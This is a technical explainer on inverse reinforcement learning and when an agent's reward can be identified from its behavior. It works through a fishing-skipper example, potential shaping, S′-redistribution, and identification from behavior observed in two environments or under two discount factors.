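# Identifying an agent's reward from its behavior in several environments

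## How a reward is inferred from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent pursues from a record of what the agent does. It reverses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a designer writes down a reward, a number for each thing the agent might do in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behavior that collects the most reward. This works for chess, where a win, a draw and a loss have obvious scores. There is no obvious score for a robot cleaning a table, but almost anyone can demonstrate the job.

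Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. They estimate people's preferences from sequences of decisions, such as workers' choices between job offers. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that their mathematics is closely related. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of is a model of travelers' route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips. It improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

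The question of whether behavior contains enough information to recover the reward predates both fields' current methods. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone observing an optimal controller could work out the costs it was minimizing.

### The parts of the problem

We can define the basic terms using the example of a skipper with one fishing boat. On any day, the boat is in one of two states, in the harbor or at a reef where the fish are. The skipper has two actions, to stay or to sail to the other location. The transition dynamics, written T, give the probability of each next state for the current state and action. In calm weather every crossing succeeds, so T(reef | harbor, sail) = 1. The states, actions and transition dynamics together make up the environment.

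The reward r(s,a) is a number for taking action a in state s. Here a day's fishing is worth 1 and a crossing costs 1 in fuel:

| State | Action | Next state in calm weather | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor | Stay | Harbor | 0 |
| Harbor | Sail | Reef | −1 |
| Reef | Stay | Reef | 1 |
| Reef | Sail | Harbor | −1 |

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. With γ = 0.9, a catch tomorrow counts for 0.9 times as much as a catch today. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and the value function, v(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onward.

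At the reef the best plan is to stay and fish, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the harbor, sailing costs 1 today and puts the boat at the reef tomorrow, so it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Waiting a day and then sailing is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. These last two numbers are action values, which the literature writes as Q:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′. An action value combines the immediate reward with the value of everything that follows. Behavior depends only on the combination, which causes much of the difficulty of the inverse problem. The skipper's best policy is to sail out and then stay at the reef.

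In the inverse problem, an observer watches an expert, an agent that presumably acts well by its own reward. The observer knows the environment and the discount factor but not the reward r. Cao and colleagues point out that the observer can recover the policy and the transition dynamics from a long enough record by counting how often the expert took each action in each state and where the action led. Their theorems therefore assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. Watching the same skipper in the same weather for more days will not remove any ambiguity that remains.

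### Imitation and prediction

An observer can use an inferred reward to train a machine to imitate the expert in the same environment. Any reward works for this if its best policy matches the expert's. The observer can also skip the reward and train a model to copy the expert's action in each state, a method called behavioral cloning.

Predicting behavior under changed conditions is much more demanding. Suppose the observer of the skipper overlooks the fuel cost and infers a reward of 1 for fishing at the reef and 0 for everything else. In calm weather this error makes no difference, since the best policy is still to sail out and stay. In winter, however, a crossing succeeds only one day in ten, and on the other nine the boat ends up back in the harbor with the fuel gone. Under the true reward, an attempt loses 1 and gives a one-in-ten chance of a position worth 10 the next day. That chance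 is worth 0.9 after discounting, so the skipper stays in. Under the inferred reward, an attempt loses nothing, so the observer predicts that she will sail every day until she gets across.

A change in discounting exposes the same error. If the skipper's γ falls to 0.4 in calm weather, the reef is worth only about 1.67, too little to justify the fuel for a crossing, but the free-crossing reward still implies that she sails.

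Economists know this problem through the Lucas critique, which Cao and colleagues cite as motivation: people change how they make decisions when a government changes the rules they face, so a pattern fitted to past decisions can fail after the change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data offered little evidence of what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and computed how the market would settle under other rates. They concluded that a lower car tax with a higher gasoline tax would leave most Danes better off, raise total tax revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Nobody had observed the market under those taxes, so the conclusion depends on the estimated preferences being correct.

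In robotics, conditions often change because the robot moves from a simulator, where demonstrations are easy to collect, to the real world. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that the expert's policy can fail when transferred directly to the new setting, and that rewards which explain the demonstrations equally well can lead to different policies there.

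### Why the problem is ill-posed

Cao and colleagues credit Russell with observing in 1998 that the inverse problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behavior does not single out one reward. The simplest example is a constant reward. If the skipper receives a reward of 5 each day whatever she does, every policy is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so every action is optimal, including the ones she took. The same argument works for any expert in any environment, so no record of optimal behavior can rule out a constant reward.

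Even if the observer excludes constant rewards by hand as uninteresting, another family of rewards mentioned by Cao and colleagues remains. These rewards give a positive value to the observed action in each state and zero to every other action. If that value is 1 in both of the skipper's states, the only optimal policy is to sail out and stay at the reef, because any other policy misses a reward in some state. This reward fits the calm-weather record perfectly. It also implies that she sails in winter, and that she acts the same way under any transition dynamics and any discount factor, because it only restates her policy as a table of rewards.

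Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They wanted to teach machines skilled behavior and to find out what reward a natural system optimizes. They called the obstacle "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of rewards all make the observed policy optimal. They proposed heuristics that pick, from this set, a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones, which a computer can find efficiently by linear programming. Such a reward may be enough for imitation. But the heuristics give no reason to believe that the expert's own reward is the one with the sharpest separation, so degeneracy remains a problem for prediction and for the study of natural systems.

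Part of the ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant c to the reward everywhere raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) and changes no comparison between actions, in this environment or any other. An observer can therefore identify the reward from behavior alone at best up to an additive constant.

### The entropy-regularized agent

An observer learns very little about the reward from a strictly optimal expert. Barring exact ties, such an expert always takes the same action in a given state. The skipper sails from the harbor every day whether sailing is better by 0.8 or by 80. Strict optimality also fits real data badly. As Rawat and Rust note, people in the same recorded state typically make different choices, which a model that permits only one action per state cannot explain.

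Most identification theorems therefore assume an entropy-regularized agent. Entropy measures how random a choice is: H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The agent maximizes the discounted total of reward plus λ times this entropy, where λ is a positive weight. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives the resulting policy for λ = 1, and the argument is the same for any λ. In a given state the agent chooses probabilities to maximize their average action value plus the bonus:

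Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + λ H(π(·|s))

Setting the derivative for each action to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, makes each probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). The maximum itself is the value of the state, v(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), and dividing by the sum gives

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, Q(s,a) is the value of taking that action and then following the best policy, and v(s) is the value of the state before the agent chooses an action. Both values now include the entropy bonuses from future steps, and v(s) also includes the bonus from the current step.

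For the skipper with λ = 1 in calm weather, solving these equations gives v(harbor) = 8.84, with action values of 8.31 for sailing and 7.96 for staying. She sails from the harbor with probability exp(8.31 − 8.84), about 59%, and stays with probability 41%. An observer can run the calculation backwards. Take logarithms of the policy for two actions a and b, subtract, and v(s) drops out:

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

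The logarithm of 0.587/0.413 is 0.35, which is how much better sailing is than staying. An observer can therefore compute the size of the advantage from the frequencies, while strictly optimal behavior would show only which action is best. An entropy-regularized agent also occasionally takes every action in every state, so the observer eventually sees where each one leads. Its action probabilities vary smoothly with the reward, whereas a strict optimizer's choice stays fixed over a range of rewards and then changes abruptly.

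In practice, λ affects how much of this information an observer can collect. At λ = 0.1, the skipper's advantage from sailing is close to the strict optimizer's 0.8, and the odds in favor of sailing are about exp(8) to 1, so she would stay in the harbor about once in 3,000 days. The theorems assume that this probability is known exactly, but an observer with a year of records would most likely see no such day and could not tell this skipper from a strict optimizer.

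Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason for people to care about the entropy, or randomness, of their own policy. In the standard economic account, people always choose the best action according to a reward that includes small daily shocks the observer cannot see. Kang proves that this account and the entropy account make identical predictions if the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution) with mean zero and a spread that matches λ. No record of states and actions can then distinguish the two accounts, so the theorems need the formula to hold but don't need the expert to value randomness.

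Other models are also in use. In one listed by Lazzati and Metelli, the expert's probabilities follow the same exponential rule, but the action values are calculated as if every later action will be optimal. With the reward in the table and the scale set to 1, the skipper sails from the harbor 69% of the time under this model, instead of 59%. An observer who assumes the wrong model will misestimate the advantage of sailing, however much behavior is recorded.

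### What λ settles

Behavior depends only on the ratio of reward to λ. Doubling both every reward and λ doubles all the values and leaves every probability unchanged. An observer who knows λ can therefore infer the expert's advantages in definite units, but one who does not know it can recover the reward at best up to a positive multiple. Many derivations, including Kang's, set λ = 1, which amounts to choosing the unit of reward. No such unit exists for a strictly optimal expert, because multiplying the reward by any positive number leaves the best actions unchanged. Cao and colleagues give this as the reason Amin and Singh (2016), who observed an expert without entropy regularization in several environments, could recover a reward only up to scale and shift.

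An unknown scale has little effect on forecasts about the same expert. If her λ stays the same, her policy in a new environment depends only on the ratio of reward to λ, which the observer has. The scale matters for comparing two experts or adding the inferred reward to another quantity, such as a cost in dollars.

Even with λ known, the observer has measured only differences between action values, and the reward is just one part of each value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces the remaining ambiguity to reward changes that shift the values of all actions in a state by the same amount and so leave the policy unchanged. The skipper's 0.35 is a gain of 1.35 from being at the reef tomorrow minus a fuel cost of 1 today. A skipper with free crossings and a gain of only 0.35 would sail from the harbor exactly as often.

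## What behavior in one environment leaves open

An observer who knows the skipper's policy, her environment, γ and λ can write down every reward that would have produced that policy, using the formula in Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues. The formula contains one free number for each state. The skipper has two states, so two numbers remain undetermined however long the observer watches.

### A reward for every value function

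The formula comes from the policy equation of the entropy-regularized agent, π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ). Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s). If we write out Q(s,a) as r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) and solve for the reward, we get

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right except v, the expert's value function. So far we know only that the true reward has this form when v is the expert's value function. Theorem 1 is stronger because it allows v to be any function of the state. If we choose any number for each state and use these numbers as v to compute r, an agent with that reward will follow the observed policy, and its value function will be the numbers we chose.

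To check the claim, take an agent with a reward built this way and call its value function V. It must satisfy

V(s) = λ log Σ exp((r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′))/λ)

where the outer sum is over actions. Try V = v. The terms in γ cancel, each exponential becomes π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ), and the sum over actions is exp(v(s)/λ) because the probabilities add up to 1. The right side is then v(s), so v solves the equation.

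It remains to show that nothing else does. Cao and colleagues write g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ for the gap between a solution and v, which turns the equation into

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ T(s′|s,a) g(s′))

The right side is an average of terms that are all at most exp(γ max g). In the state where g is largest, this means max g ≤ γ max g. Since γ is below 1, max g cannot be positive. The same argument in the state where g is smallest shows that min g cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the policy equation gives back π.

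Here are three of the rewards that fit the skipper's behavior in calm weather with λ = 1:

| State | Action | True reward | Free trips out | v = 0 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor | Stay | 0 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Harbor | Sail | −1 | 0 | −0.53 |
| Reef | Stay | 1 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Reef | Sail | −1 | −2.11 | −3.39 |

Under all three rewards, she sails from the harbor on 59% of days and leaves the reef on about 3%. The middle reward comes from lowering v(reef) from 10.34 to 9.23 and keeping v(harbor) at 8.84. This removes the penalty for the trip out, increases the penalty for the trip home and slightly reduces the reward for fishing, and the changes offset each other exactly. In winter, when only one crossing in ten succeeds, they no longer do, and she sails out on 37% of days under the true reward, 53% under the middle one and 59% under the last.

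The last reward is λ log π(a|s), which again only restates the policy. Every state has value zero under this reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one next state over another. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume something similar. Maximum-entropy methods, for example, treat a sequence of states and actions as more probable the higher its total reward. They compare this to assuming a constant value function, and so a myopic expert. By Theorem 1, such an assumption can fit any policy that gives every action some probability, so a good fit in the original environment is no evidence that the expert is myopic.

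### Counting the free numbers

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward on states and actions consists of n × k numbers. The policy gives only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one value v(s) for each state. The skipper has four rewards and two independent action frequencies, so two numbers are undetermined.

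One of the n missing numbers doesn't affect predictions, because raising v by c in every state adds the same amount, (1 − γ)c, to every reward, and no behavior can reveal such a constant. The other n − 1 can change predictions about a new environment, as they did for the skipper in winter. Having more actions to choose from reduces the missing share of the reward, which is 1/k, but one number per state is still missing.

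A deadline does not by itself help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues derive the same formula for an expert who acts for a fixed number of steps, if the reward can change from step to step. The observer can then choose v freely for every state at every step before the last.

### Potential shaping

People who design rewards already knew about some of this ambiguity. To help a machine learn faster, they can add extra rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping, but the machine may then learn the wrong behavior. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

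Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids such loops. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add this to the reward for each move from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back down. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted total of the extra rewards is

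[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The sum telescopes. The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the later intermediate terms cancel in the same way, and after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. With finitely many states, Φ is bounded, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows and the total is −Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence this total, because it depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and leaves the differences between those values unchanged. The argument also applies to the entropy-regularized agent, because the entropy bonus depends on the agent's probabilities and not on the reward.

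The terms cancel along every possible sequence of states, so the cancellation holds for any transition dynamics. However, it requires the discount factor in the shaping term to equal the agent's own.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential shaping or multiplication by a positive number may lead to suboptimal policies. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

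The converse concerns changes that are safe in all environments. An observer who has watched an expert in one known environment faces a larger set of candidates, and Cao and colleagues note that shaping potentials do not describe all of them. Theorem 1 shows how the two results are connected. Take two rewards r₁ and r₂ from its family, built from the value functions v₁ and v₂, and let Φ = v₁ − v₂. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

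r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = γ Σ T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the shaping term of Ng and colleagues, except that Φ(s′) is averaged over the next states under the observed dynamics. For example, the reward that makes the skipper's trips out free is her true reward shaped with a potential of 1.11 at the reef and 0 in the harbor.

### A three-state example

In the following example, the agent has only one real decision, which it makes in state S. The action left leads to state A and the action right leads to state B. Once in A or B, the agent stays there forever, whichever action it takes. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 for going left in S and 0 for everything else. In S, left is therefore worth 1 and right is worth 0.

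Shaping this reward with Φ(B) = 10 and Φ = 0 in the other two states adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward for moving from S to B, and 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to the reward for each step spent in B. The rewards for moving to A and for staying there don't change. The shaped reward, as a table over states and actions, is 1 for left in S, 9 for right in S and −1 for either action in B.

This reward is very different from the true one, but it produces the same behavior. An agent that goes right collects 9 and then loses 1 on every later step. The discounted sum of those losses is −10 on arrival in B, or −9 when discounted one more step back to the choice. Going right is worth 9 − 9 = 0 and going left is worth 1, as before. An entropy-regularized agent with λ = 1 goes left 73% of the time under either reward.

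Suppose the destinations are swapped, so that left leads to B and right to A. Under the true reward, left is still worth 1 and right 0. Under the shaped table, left earns 1 but leads to the losses in B, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8, while right earns 9 and loses nothing. With λ = 1, an observer using the shaped table would expect the agent to go left about once in 24 million visits to S, but under the true reward it would go left on 73% of visits.

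Next, we restore the original destinations and lower γ to 0.5. The later losses in B then add up to only 2 on arrival, or 1 when discounted back to S. Under the shaped table, right is worth 9 − 1 = 8 and left is worth 1, so the prediction is wrong again.

Smaller changes can have the same effect. With this potential, the shaped table favors right once γ falls below 8/9, or about 0.889. If right leads to B as before and left leads there only some of the time, the table favors right once left's chance of leading to B exceeds one in nine. A larger potential makes the prediction more fragile. With Φ(B) = 1,000, a chance of about one in 900 is enough. The agent's behavior in the original environment is the same for every value of Φ(B), so the observer cannot use it to put an upper limit on this sensitivity.

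### Where the old dynamics enter the reward

The failure after the swap comes from how we wrote down the shaped reward. The shaping term gives 9 for arriving in B from S. In the original environment only right leads to B, so we entered the 9 in the table as a reward for going right, which built the original dynamics into the reward. After the swap, the table still rewarded going right, although right no longer led to B.

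Suppose instead that the reward keeps its dependence on the next state. It then pays 1 for going left in S, plus 9 for any move from S to B, minus 1 for each step in B. After the swap, left earns 1 + 9 and then loses 9, for a total of 1. Right leads to A and earns 0. The prediction is correct, as the telescoping argument guarantees for any transition dynamics. Each cell in the table below gives the value of left first and then the value of right:

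| Reward | Original | Destinations swapped | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Shaped, on state and action | 1, 0 | −8, 9 | 1, 8 |
| Shaped, on next state | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 8 |

The next-state version still fails when γ changes, because its shaping term was built for a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent discounts by a different factor γ′, the terms no longer cancel, and each state it reaches at step t adds (γ − γ′)Φ(sₜ), discounted by γ′ for each step after the first. In the example, where γ′ = 0.5, this is 0.4 × 10 = 4 on arrival in B, then 2, then 1 and so on. These add up to 8, the false value of going right.

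This distinction is easy to miss, so people may blame shaping itself for failures under new dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for "disentangled" rewards, which keep the expert's optimal policy when the dynamics change. They argue that a shaped reward may not be robust to such changes. They state this claim for rewards that depend on the next state, where it contradicts the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which holds for every transition dynamics. The paper's example is still sound, because its shaped reward depends only on the state and action. It assumes deterministic dynamics and writes the shaping term as γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s), where T(s,a) is the state the action led to under the old dynamics. The reward therefore has the old dynamics built into it, as in our table.

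Cao and colleagues remark that next-state rewards add no generality in a single environment, since an observer can always replace such a reward with its average for each state and action. But the average depends on T, so an observer who plans to use the reward under other dynamics should not treat the two forms as interchangeable.

Nor can an observer solve the problem by rewriting an inferred reward in next-state form. Suppose the observer takes the formula in Theorem 1 and puts v(s′) in place of its average:

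λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s′)

This is the reward λ log π(a|s) shaped with the potential −v. The shaping has no effect on the agent's policy under any dynamics, whatever v the observer picks, and the remaining term, λ log π(a|s), makes the agent repeat its old policy. For the skipper in winter, this reward gives 59% instead of the correct 37%, even if the observer knows her true value function. Adding shaping in next-state form to the true reward is harmless, but the observer starts from behavior and does not know which part of an inferred reward is the shaping.

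### What no policy can distinguish

Allowing the reward to depend on the next state adds another ambiguity. In the original three-state environment, left always leads to A, so the expert behaves the same way whether it is rewarded for going left or for arriving in A. After the swap, when right leads to A, an expert rewarded for going left still goes left, while one rewarded for arriving in A goes right.

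*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls changes of this kind S′-redistribution. The term covers any change to a reward that depends on the next state, as long as the average reward for each state and action stays the same under the given dynamics. Transitions with probability zero do not affect the average, so their rewards can take any value. Where an action has several possible outcomes, the reward for one can rise if the rewards for others fall enough to keep the average the same.

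The skipper's winter fuel cost is an example of the second case. She pays 1 for each attempt to leave the harbor, whether or not she gets through. A reward of 8 for a successful crossing and −2 for a failed one would give the same winter average, 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1, so her winter behavior cannot rule it out. In calm weather, every crossing succeeds and would earn 8. Her best plan under this reward would then be to go back and forth between the harbor and the reef without ever fishing, like the cyclist riding in circles.

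Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to the reward are invisible in several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of it. Three of their results concern models of an expert's policy, and a fourth concerns the action values themselves:

| What the observer knows exactly | Changes to the reward that remain invisible |
|---|---|
| Action values | S′-redistribution |
| Policy of an entropy-regularized agent | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
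| Policy that follows the exponential rule but values actions as if all later choices were optimal | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Every optimal action in each state | All changes that preserve the set of optimal actions |

The ambiguity in the first row applies to all the others, because anything computed from the action values has at least the same ambiguity as they do. No model in which the reward affects behavior only through those values can therefore remove S′-redistribution. A reward that depends on the next state also has more unknowns. In the three-state example, it consists of 18 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The policy still supplies only three numbers, which leaves 15 undetermined, compared with three for a reward on states and actions.

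The last row covers the strictly optimal expert. To build a reward that fits, the observer again picks an arbitrary value ψ(s) for each state. An action's average reward plus the average discounted value of the next state must equal ψ(s) if the action is optimal, and fall short of ψ(s) by any positive amount if it is not. For an entropy-regularized agent, the frequency of each action fixes the shortfall at −λ log π(a|s), but ψ is still arbitrary.

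In practice an observer sees a record of states and actions, and so can learn the policy only in states the expert can reach. Skalse and colleagues show that, for the entropy-regularized agent, this adds only one ambiguity, which is in the rewards for transitions that can never occur from the expert's starting states. A strictly optimal expert may also avoid states it could reach. The rewards in those states can vary widely, as long as they do not make it better for the expert to leave the states it visits.

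Other kinds of data leave much less uncertainty about the reward. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two short stretches of behavior, and the log-odds of choosing one over the other are proportional to the difference in total reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the choice probabilities then determine the reward of every possible transition, if the observer knows the constant of proportionality. The person can be asked to compare a single transition with doing nothing, which isolates that transition's reward from the rewards of everything that follows. The result depends heavily on people choosing the lower-reward stretch exactly as often as this model predicts.

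### The cost of using the reward elsewhere

Skalse and colleagues show that data from any of the three kinds of expert is enough to find an optimal policy for the expert's own environment, but they prove a strong negative result for new environments. For any two transition dynamics and any table of target rewards for states and actions, there is a reward that is indistinguishable from the true one under the first dynamics and whose averages under the second match the table at every state-action pair where the two dynamics differ.

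The proof needs only two equations for each state and action, one fixing the average reward under the old probabilities and one under the new. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. The skipper's rewards of 8 and −2 solve them for a winter average of −1 and a calm-weather average of 8. We could have chosen any other calm-weather average.

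Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this result and treat dynamics and discounting separately. If an expert's behavior does not distinguish rewards that differ by S′-redistribution, a reward that fits the behavior may give the wrong optimal policies under any other transition dynamics. If it does not distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, the same is true under any other discount factor, except in environments where actions have no influence on the next state. Two rewards that fit the same behavior can also be as far apart in the new setting as the paper's distance measure allows, even if the dynamics or the discount factor have barely changed. These results describe the worst case over all the rewards that fit, and they do not measure how wrong a typical inferred reward would be.

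The result for new dynamics relies on rewards that can depend on the next state. An observer who is confident that the true reward depends only on the state and action can rule out S′-redistribution, and Skalse and colleagues note in an appendix that this restriction also limits potential shaping in most environments. Considerable ambiguity still remains. Shaping a state-action reward and then averaging over the next state gives another state-action reward with the same policy, even though the shaped reward may depend on the next state before averaging. By Theorem 1, these combined changes have n free numbers under any dynamics. The shaped table in the three-state example came from one such change, and it failed when the destinations changed.

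Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each one rules out some reward that the other allows. Within a single environment, most sources they examined leave similar ambiguities, but behavior under different dynamics leaves different ones. In the three-state example, seeing the expert go left 73% of the time after the swap would rule out the shaped table. For rewards on states and actions, Cao and colleagues prove that behavior in two sufficiently different environments can narrow the candidates to a single reward, up to a constant.

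## When two environments or two discount factors settle the reward

Theorem 1 gives the observer the set of all rewards that fit the skipper's behavior in calm weather. Observing a skipper with the same reward under other dynamics, or with another discount factor, gives a second set, and the true reward must be in both. If the rewards common to both sets differ only by a constant, the observer has identified the true reward up to a constant.

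### Equating the two lists

Suppose expert 1 acts under transition dynamics T₁ with discount factor γ₁, and expert 2 acts under T₂ with γ₂. They have the same states, actions and reward r(s,a), and the observer knows both policies. Theorem 1 then describes the reward in two ways:

r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′)

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

Setting the right sides equal removes the reward:

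[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′)] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)] = λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s))

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem in this form. The observer knows the right side and has to find the two value functions. With n states, these are 2n unknown numbers. Each state and action gives one linear equation, so k actions give n × k equations, which can be solved with ordinary linear algebra. Two actions already give as many equations as unknowns, though some equations may be redundant. Once the observer has v₁, the formula from Theorem 1 gives the reward.

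### The skipper in a second environment

The skipper's case is small enough to solve by hand. We again take λ = 1, and we set the reward for staying in the harbor to 0, which fixes the constant that no behavior can reveal. Three rewards are then unknown. In calm weather with γ = 0.9, Theorem 1 expresses all three through a single number x, the value of the reef minus the value of the harbor:

- r(harbor, sail) = 0.35 − 0.9x
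- r(reef, stay) = 0.85 + 0.1x
- r(reef, sail) = −2.50 + x

The true value, x = 1.50, gives the true rewards of −1, 1 and −1. x = 0.39 gives the reward with free trips out, and x = 0 gives the one that restates her policy. So apart from the constant, calm weather leaves one degree of freedom, and the candidates form a line in a three-dimensional space of rewards.

Now let the two actions swap their effects. Staying means leaving the engine off, and sailing means running it. Suppose a strong current carries a drifting boat to the other location by the next day, while a boat with its engine running just holds its place. A day with the engine on still costs 1 in fuel, and a day at the reef with the engine off still earns 1. Under these dynamics the skipper runs the engine on 19% of her days in the harbor and 18% of her days at the reef. If y is the new difference in value between reef and harbor,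 the candidates are:

- r(harbor, sail) = −1.47 + 0.9y
- r(reef, stay) = 0.01 + 1.9y
- r(reef, sail) = −1.52 + y

The reward for sailing from the harbor must be the same in both lists, so 0.35 − 0.9x = −1.47 + 0.9y, or x + y = 2.02. Equating the rewards for staying at the reef gives 0.85 + 0.1x = 0.01 + 1.9y. These equations have one solution, x = 1.50 and y = 0.52, and substituting these values into either list gives the true rewards. The equation for sailing at the reef follows from the other two.

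In calm weather, a high value for the reef makes her more willing to run the engine in the harbor, but in the current it makes her more willing to turn the engine off, which is why the current exposes a false reward. The reward with free trips out matches her calm-weather behavior perfectly, but in the current it implies that she runs the engine on 46% of harbor days and 5% of reef days.

A second environment can be informative even if the skipper has no control over where she goes. Suppose that every night a coin toss decides whether a tug takes the boat to the harbor or the reef, whatever she did that day. Both actions now have the same future, so her preference between them depends only on today's reward. She sails on 27% of harbor days, which gives log-odds of about −1, the fuel cost. She sails on 12% of reef days, which gives log-odds of about −2, the fuel cost plus the lost catch.

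These choices don't show whether a day at the reef is better than a day in the harbor, because she never gets to choose between the two. The calm-weather record supplies that comparison. Setting 0.35 − 0.9x equal to −1 gives x = 1.50, and the rest of the reward follows. Observing a skipper with a discount factor of zero would be equally useful in any weather, because she too would consider only today's reward.

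The same equations show that a second environment with any dynamics other than those of calm weather would settle this skipper's reward, as long as γ stays at 0.9. But two settings can fail to settle it if both the dynamics and the discount factor change. Take a skipper with γ = 0.95 in calm weather, except that on one night in 19 a tug tows her boat back to the harbor regardless of what she did. Her choice of action affects tomorrow only if the tug stays away, so tomorrow's difference counts for 0.95 × 18/19 = 0.9. The tow adds the same amount to the value of every action. She therefore behaves exactly like the original skipper, and the observer learns nothing more from her, although her environment and discount factor are both different.

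### The value-distinguishing condition

To find out in general when the equations settle the reward, suppose they have two solutions, v₁ and v₂ on the one hand and v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ on the other. Both produce the same right side, so subtracting one set of equations from the other leaves

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) w₂(s′) for every state s and action a

The left side of the equation is a change to the reward that we cannot detect from expert 1's behavior, and the right side is one we cannot detect from expert 2's. The left side is the potential shaping from the previous section, averaged over the next state, with the sign reversed. A solution to the equation is a single change to the reward that we cannot detect from either expert's behavior.

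The equation always has solutions in which w₁ and w₂ are constant. If w₁ is c/(1 − γ₁) and w₂ is c/(1 − γ₂) in every state, both sides equal c, which amounts to adding c to the reward everywhere. Cao and colleagues call a pair of settings value-distinguishing if every solution has a constant w₁ or a constant w₂. Rolland and colleagues show that if one is constant, the other must be too.

Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues states that if two entropy-regularized experts have the same reward and their settings are value-distinguishing, then either no reward is consistent with both policies, or the observer can identify the reward up to a constant. The short proof uses the standard fact that any two solutions of a linear equation differ by a solution of the corresponding homogeneous equation, which here is the equation for w₁ and w₂. Because the settings are value-distinguishing, v₁ can vary only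 by a constant, and so can the reward computed from it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result geometrically. Each expert's behavior is consistent with a space of rewards that extends from the true one in every direction the behavior does not determine. With two experts, only the overlap of their spaces remains. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if the only direction the spaces share is the one that adds a constant. For the skipper, once we fix the constant, the spaces for calm weather and for the current are two lines that cross at the true reward. The occasional tow gives the same line as calm weather.

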